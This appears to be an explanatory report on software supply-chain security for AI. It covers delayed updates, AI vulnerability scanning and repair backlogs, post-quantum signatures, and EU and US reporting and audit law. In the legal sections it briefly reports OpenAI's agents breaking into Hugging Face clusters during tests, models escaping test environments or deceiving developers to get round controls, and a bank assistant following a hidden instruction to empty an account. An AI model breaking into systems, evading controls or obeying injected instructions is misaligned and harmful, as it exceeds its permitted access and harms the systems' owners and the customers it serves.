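Many malicious releases disappear from registries within hours, so a company can avoid them by refusing very new versions. Suppose a company has 500 projects, and each installs the newest version of a package once a day at a random time. An attacker's release stays on the registry for 104 minutes, as the malicious LiteLLM release did in October. That is about 7% of a day, so around 36 projects would install it, but none would if the company waited a day before installing new versions.

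The same rule delays repairs. The last column below is for an urgent fix for a flaw that attackers began exploiting seven days before the fix came out, in line with Mandiant's estimated average time to exploit for 2025.

| Waiting period | Projects that install the malicious release | Longest exposure window for the urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 36 | 8 days |
| 1 hour | About 15 | Just over 8 days |
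| 1 day | 0 | 9 days |
| 3 days | 0 | 11 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 15 days |

In this example, a one-day wait gives complete protection and lengthens the exposure window by only a day. A longer wait helps protect against malware that researchers take longer to find. Even a week's wait adds no delay for a company that takes 55 days to install a fix, because the release is old enough by then, but it does delay organisations that install fixes quickly.

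Delaying updates is also becoming more dangerous. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. So a company needs a way to skip the wait for urgent fixes. Attackers could easily abuse an automatic exception for anything labelled "security update" by using that label themselves. It is safer for a person to approve one specific version after finding an advisory from a source the package's publisher does not control.

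Waiting would be less effective if malicious releases were discovered only when they harmed someone. Security companies' scanners quickly detected the October release, and they would still examine new packages if every customer waited. But the March release was discovered only after a crash on a user's computer, and a one-week wait will not protect against malicious code that stays dormant for two weeks.

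### Fewer outside packages and less exposed code

A company that removes a dependency no longer has to check it, wait for its updates or respond when someone compromises it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude is helping to write the replacements. AI has made this cheaper, but the new code can contain new flaws, and nobody outside the company will find and report them. The approach makes most sense for small packages that do simple jobs. Replacing a cryptography library that specialists have examined for years could easily make a company less secure.

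Developers can also make the code they keep harder for attackers to reach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic used Claude in October to search 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to attackers. Claude examined more than five million lines and flagged 493 issues. All eleven projects that were supposed to require a login had code that ran for people who had not logged in.

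Claude also found 162 combinations of security settings that the software accepted without warning, 94 of which turned off a protection. In one case, which had existed for 21 years, an administrator could require every client to present a certificate and then choose another setting meant only to delay the check. The second setting cancelled the check, so the server accepted anyone.

Closing off unnecessary code reduces the harm from undiscovered flaws, even if attackers are the first to find them. However, some users may rely on the features a project restricts. The 493 issues are Claude's findings, and maintainers may disagree with some.

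### Project Glasswing's findings and repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

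Outsiders cannot measure how many of these faults the partners have repaired, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. More information is public about the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. The table combines the May totals published by Openwall (2026) and Anthropic with the November totals from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard.

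| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over this period, Anthropic sent maintainers an average of about 21 reports a day, and they released about three fixes a day. The number of reports without a fix tripled, even though the share with one doubled.

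VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker figure of only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which rose from 202 to 217. Anthropic's broader total includes every reported flaw for which it knows of a released fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck post, puts that total at 421 in September, and it had risen by 208 by November. VulnCheck's figure therefore understates the pace of repair. Even at the faster pace of almost four fixes a day, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports.

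Some of those reports will never need a fix. Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Its outside reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be real, but they had examined only 6,376, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to repair. Claude tends to overstate severity as well. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

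### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

Checking reports takes time, and Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up. In October, the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of 97 serious findings from an early version. Professional testers judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicated and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

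The maintainer of curl, Daniel Stenberg, had a worse experience. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 reports that were published, 19 did not describe security flaws, six were low-severity and nine were still awaiting a decision. The two results are not directly comparable, because the testers saw only findings that Claude rated high or critical, and curl is unusually well audited. But they show how a scanner can be accurate on average and still waste much of one maintainer's time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because it was receiving so many from all sources.

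VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because the purpose of finding them early is to fix them before anyone exploits them. The low count still suggests that maintainers should handle the most dangerous reports first instead of trying to clear the whole list.

Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and proposes fixes, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is roughly 30 times the average rate for flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Companies can assign staff to repairs, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

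Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying this is "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". The total does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain, but it is good evidence that an organisation with enough staff and access to a strong model can repair large numbers of flaws.

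A released fix may also take a long time to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers add to a project's main code but forget to include in the versions people install. Attackers can read the repaired code and work out the flaw, while users have no update to install. Once a critical update exists, large companies take more than 40 days on average to install it, a Red Hat manager estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*.

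Flaws in open-source software are currently found much faster than they are fixed. More engineers could narrow the gap. Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested fixes, and the security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers to similar work. The number of fixes installed will be a better measure of success than the money and engineers promised.

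Deadlines for fixing flaws may get shorter. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon. But if a project cannot finish a fix in 30 days, publication would give attackers the details while users are still unprotected.

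### Outages and hurried fixes

Installing many fixes quickly can disrupt services. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

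The National Security Agency's outage did have an indirect connection with AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is one official's explanation of one outage, and it would be wrong to blame the whole series on patching.

The risk of an outage grows with the number of fixes. If each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 50 a month has about a 5% chance of at least one outage each month. With 250 fixes, the chance is about 22%. Such a fivefold increase is realistic, since a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

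Operators can reduce this risk without waiting weeks. They can install a fix on 1% of their computers, watch for problems for a few hours and then continue in larger groups, with a tested way to return to the old version. If attackers are already using a flaw, operators may be able to turn off the affected feature immediately and test the full fix before turning it back on. Staged installation works less well for a single central system because there is no small group of machines to try first.

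### Changing the cryptography behind signatures

Signatures and provenance records are only as reliable as the mathematics behind them. In the RSA example, anyone who can factor n can calculate the private key and sign a malicious update that passes every check. A large enough quantum computer could quickly factor even very large numbers and could break elliptic-curve signatures, the other common type. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on a different problem involving mathematical structures called lattices.

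In early December 2026, US officials urged organisations to move to new methods faster because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Without the details, outsiders cannot judge which systems are most exposed. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November.

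Anthropic's results matter for the choice of replacement because they include a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-DSA. They expect the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the move. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

Larger signatures are not a serious obstacle for packages and models. A common version of ML-DSA produces signatures of about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature, but both are negligible next to a model of many gigabytes. Finding every program and device that checks signatures and updating it to accept the new kind takes longer. Some devices have a public key permanently built into their hardware, so their owners may have to replace them.

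During the change to a new type of signature, a publisher can attach both an old and a new signature to each file so that older software keeps working. Updated software should require the new signature. If it accepts either signature, an attacker who can forge the old kind can leave the new one out.

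## Laws, standards and audits

Very few laws specify which checks and repairs a developer must carry out. EU law requires an adequate level of security but does not define "adequate". Three US states require the largest developers to describe their own security practices and follow them as described. The rules on reporting incidents are more precise, but most do not cover a theft of model weights if nobody is injured.

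### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest security duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause widespread harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that protection should cover the model's entire life cycle. It mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but sets no minimum level of protection.

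Developers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the copying of its weights, within five days of learning of it. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the law may not require developers to report a theft that causes no such harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

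The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The bank's assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it only answers questions, but it would if it assessed loan applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead the model. The provider also needs written agreements with its suppliers for the necessary information and technical access, although most free open-source components are exempt.

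None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The bank could therefore run a credit-scoring model for another year with no duty under Article 15 to guard against data poisoning.

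The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must:

- send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for a flaw, or within a month of the notification for an incident
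- tell affected users, with advice on protecting themselves where necessary

An incident that puts malicious code into a product is severe under this law, so an attack like October's on LiteLLM could qualify if the manufacturer sells the product in the EU. The law also covers a chatbot's phone app and the developer's servers that the app needs. Volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose are exempt. The rest of the law, which requires secure design and security updates, applies from December 2027.

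### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These thresholds cover only the largest developers and exclude nearly all their suppliers, including annotation firms, model hubs and makers of software packages.

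| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Reporting in January 2027, security framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Security of weights | Publish a description of the protection and follow it | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
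| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The laws require developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. None of the laws defines "unreleased". The sensible reading is that it covers all weights a developer has not published, including those of models it offers through an API. In the public version, developers may omit details that would help attackers.

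No state sets a minimum security level. A developer could comply by promising SL2 and keeping that promise, even if its model would interest a major foreign intelligence service. A developer can be fined for breaking its own promise or making a false statement about keeping it, which may tempt developers to promise less. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest developer covered, whereas the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

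A theft of weights counts as a reportable incident in California only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. If a foreign government copied all the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, this clause would not require the developer to tell any of the three states. The whistleblower section of California's law uses a broader definition that includes property damage, but only to help decide which employees the law protects.

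The July intrusion into Hugging Face would probably also have fallen outside the duty. It injured nobody, and the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. One remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether an escape from a test environment meets that description.

### The White House Accord

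At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its "four layers" of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor examines it, and a committee of the board reviews the results.

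The companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" hold the board review by then. Hiring an auditor within four weeks is feasible, but the auditor will start work before the companies have to finish the standards.

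The Accord mainly concerns what models do. Its controls should stop a model from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, but the published commitments contain no specific duty to protect weights from theft. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The agreement seems to have no legal force, and nothing published gives the new federal task force a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord but did not might in principle face a case for deceiving customers, but one that only missed a deadline would risk little more than embarrassment.

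A June executive order created another voluntary arrangement. It gives the government 30 days to examine powerful models before release, down from 90 in a draft, and sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity information, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### How voluntary standards can become binding

Technical standards give more practical detail than any of these laws. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, a guide to secure development for generative AI. It advises developers to protect weights from unauthorised access and changes, and to check training data for signs of tampering before using it. Another NIST document, AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI and the known defences, so that developers and auditors can use the same terms.

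ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of basic security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers and operators have to keep track of their models, data and prompts, secure their supply chain, test before release, and monitor the system afterwards. The standard covers much more than the weights of a few frontier models and would be useful to the bank.

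Like the allied guidance on AI supply chains, these standards are voluntary, and following the ETSI standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. They can still become binding indirectly. The bank could write EN 304 223 into its contract with the firm that runs its assistant, and sue if the firm ignored it. The three state laws also require a developer to describe how it builds national and international standards into its framework. If a developer writes there that it follows a NIST guide but does not, the state can fine it.

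### Reporting deadlines and the speed of attacks

The legal deadlines are much longer than the most damaging part of many attacks. The table shows these deadlines alongside events from 2026. The deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so the delay from the start of an attack is longer.

| Event or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Malicious TanStack code reaches Grafana's build computers | Under a minute |
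| Users download the malicious LiteLLM release about 49,000 times | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| The attacker tests cloud credentials stolen through LiteLLM | About 4½ hours |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator-level access across several Hugging Face clusters | Less than 13 hours |
| Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours |
| Report under the New York and Illinois laws | 72 hours |
| Report of copied weights under the EU Code of Practice | 5 days |
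| Report under California's law | 15 days |

A shorter reporting deadline removes only part of the delay, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time before discovery was 14 days. With that delay, a report would reach California 29 days after the break-in and New York after 17 days. For spies and workers using false identities, the median was 122 days, so the reports would arrive after 137 and 125 days. Earlier detection would therefore help much more against spies than a shorter deadline would.

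Very short deadlines also create problems, because the same few people may have to stop the attack, replace credentials and write the report in the first hours. Early findings are often wrong too, as they were about LiteLLM's token leak. The Cyber Resilience Act handles these problems reasonably well by requiring a brief warning first and details later. Under even stricter EU financial rules, the bank has to send a first notice within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major.

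### What reports can still do

A report can help later victims even if it comes too late for the first ones. A warning two weeks after the March attack on LiteLLM could still have prompted affected companies to replace keys that thieves might otherwise use for months.

Incident reports can also reveal that affected companies share a supplier. The Next Web reports that three AI companies whose models broke into outsiders' systems during tests in the summer of 2026 had all used the same testing firm, Irregular. If an office had promptly received the first company's report, it could have told Irregular's other customers to check their own tests. The companies disclosed all of these incidents themselves, and no regulator discovered any.

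The state laws are poorly designed for such warnings. They let officials share reports with other parts of government but do not require them to alert other developers, and they exempt the reports from public-records requests. Companies may write more frankly if attackers and lawyers cannot read their reports, but officials could still publish the method of attack without naming the victim. The Cyber Resilience Act is better in this respect because it requires manufacturers to inform affected users directly.

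Over several years, reports could also show which attacks are common and which defences fail. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The first totals may be close to zero because so few companies are covered and the threshold is so high. Such low totals would not be evidence that attacks on AI developers are rare.

Filing a report does not stop an attack in progress or recover copied weights. During a fast-moving package attack, public alerts from security researchers are far more useful because they can appear within half an hour.

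### What governments do not know about weight theft

In October 2026 Representative Ro Khanna sent letters asking for data on the theft of model weights, which suggests that lawmakers have no reliable count of these thefts. The existing state laws will not provide one, because they leave out thefts that cause no injury.

In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they vet staff with privileged access, which insider threats they have in common, and whether they believe they can "robustly secure" their model weights (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). A regulator with inspection powers would already have some of this information.

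The government also lacks information about the models that operators use. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is "hard to track". If researchers found a backdoor in one of these models, officials would not know whom to warn. The report's recommendations include finding out what organisations are running and sharing more information about threats. An inventory of AI components would help with both.

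The federal task force may recommend stronger reporting rules. Its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. A law requiring developers to report any confirmed copying of frontier weights, whether or not it caused injury, would close the largest gap in the reporting rules, although undetected thefts would still go unreported.

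### Fixed requirements or required outcomes

A fixed requirement names a measure, such as multifactor login or two approvals before anyone can copy the weights. An inspector can check it quickly, and a small operator knows what to buy. Fixed rules can also work well when most organisations fall far short of them. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, requires its members to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. If attackers start exploiting a flaw seven days before its fix is released, this deadline cuts the exposure from 62 days in the earlier example to at most 21.

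Fixed rules become outdated, and companies may stop improving their security once they meet them. A rule written in 2024 that required every model file to pass a pickle scanner would have locked in unreliable tools. A strict deadline for updates could also push companies to install a tampered release before anyone has examined it.

An outcome-based rule states what the security must achieve and leaves the method to the company, which can then change its defences as attacks change. The AI Act's "adequate level" is a very loose example. A stricter rule would require the company to keep out major criminal groups, which is roughly what SL3 means. But an inspector cannot directly observe whether a system would stop such a group, and even RAND's experts disagreed about SL3. Simulated attacks provide some evidence, although a failed attack may only mean that the testers were not skilled enough.

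A law can safely require revoking exposed keys, limiting permissions and keeping an inventory, because these practices will still be sensible in five years. Defences against prompt injection change within months, so a law that required a specific one would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### Independent audits or self-assessment

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. New York's final law omits a similar requirement that was in earlier drafts and sets lower fines than they did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

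Audits are useful because companies have reasons to overrate their own security. Better security slows research, and customers cannot tell how secure a company is. Self-assessments can still be frank, as Anthropic's August risk report was. But the rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 became public only through unnamed sources. If audits were published, such comparisons would depend less on leaks.

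Critics doubt that anyone can audit AI safety objectively. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the industry group TechNet objected to private auditors making "highly subjective determinations". The state Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then added requirements, and the final text says auditors must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

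These rules address Curran's objection better than they address TechNet's. The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A developer that promises little in its framework could therefore pass even if a spy agency could easily defeat its security. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may reveal such weaknesses, but the developer can remove sensitive passages before publishing the report.

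A yearly audit also misses short-lived changes, such as LiteLLM's relaxed release rule in the week of the October attack. If a safeguard lapses at a random time, the next annual audit is six months away on average. Continuous automatic checks are better at catching such failures, and an auditor can then examine whether the checks work.

Auditors are also suppliers, and their access to valuable information creates a security risk. The Illinois law reduces this risk by letting developers keep documents on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions also make an auditor's work harder, and a developer could use them to hide problems. Independent audits seem worthwhile despite these drawbacks for the few developers whose model weights would attract foreign states. A bank with a simple assistant can probably rely on self-assessment against the ETSI standard, with outside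 tests of the assistant's riskiest functions.

### Whether developers or operators should be liable

The state laws do little to settle who pays when an attack harms someone. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue, and New York's expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Victims can still use older laws on negligence, contracts or data protection.

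Those who want developers to be liable point out that only developers can examine the training data, change how the base model behaves and fix it for every customer at once. An operator has little chance of finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Developers are also usually richer than the businesses that rent their models, and they might spend more on security if they had to pay for damage.

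Developers can reply that they do not control how others use a model. If the bank lets its assistant make payments without confirmation, and the assistant follows a hidden instruction to empty an account, the bank chose the permission that made the theft possible. A developer that publishes open weights cannot see who runs the model or how they have altered it. Broad liability could lead such developers to stop publishing, which would deprive defenders of models they can run themselves.

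Holding each party responsible for what it can control makes the most sense. The developer would answer for tampering in its own training and release process, and the operator for excessive permissions, missing updates and exposed keys. This division is less useful when nobody can establish the cause or the developer is out of legal reach, as with the German bank. The operator will then often have to pay first and try to recover the money from its suppliers, so it has good reason to ask for logs, prompt notice of incidents and compensation in its contracts.

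The EU is moving some of the risk to manufacturers. Its Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can be liable if their products lack necessary security updates. Victims can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. A bank customer who lost money through a hijacked assistant would have to rely on other laws.
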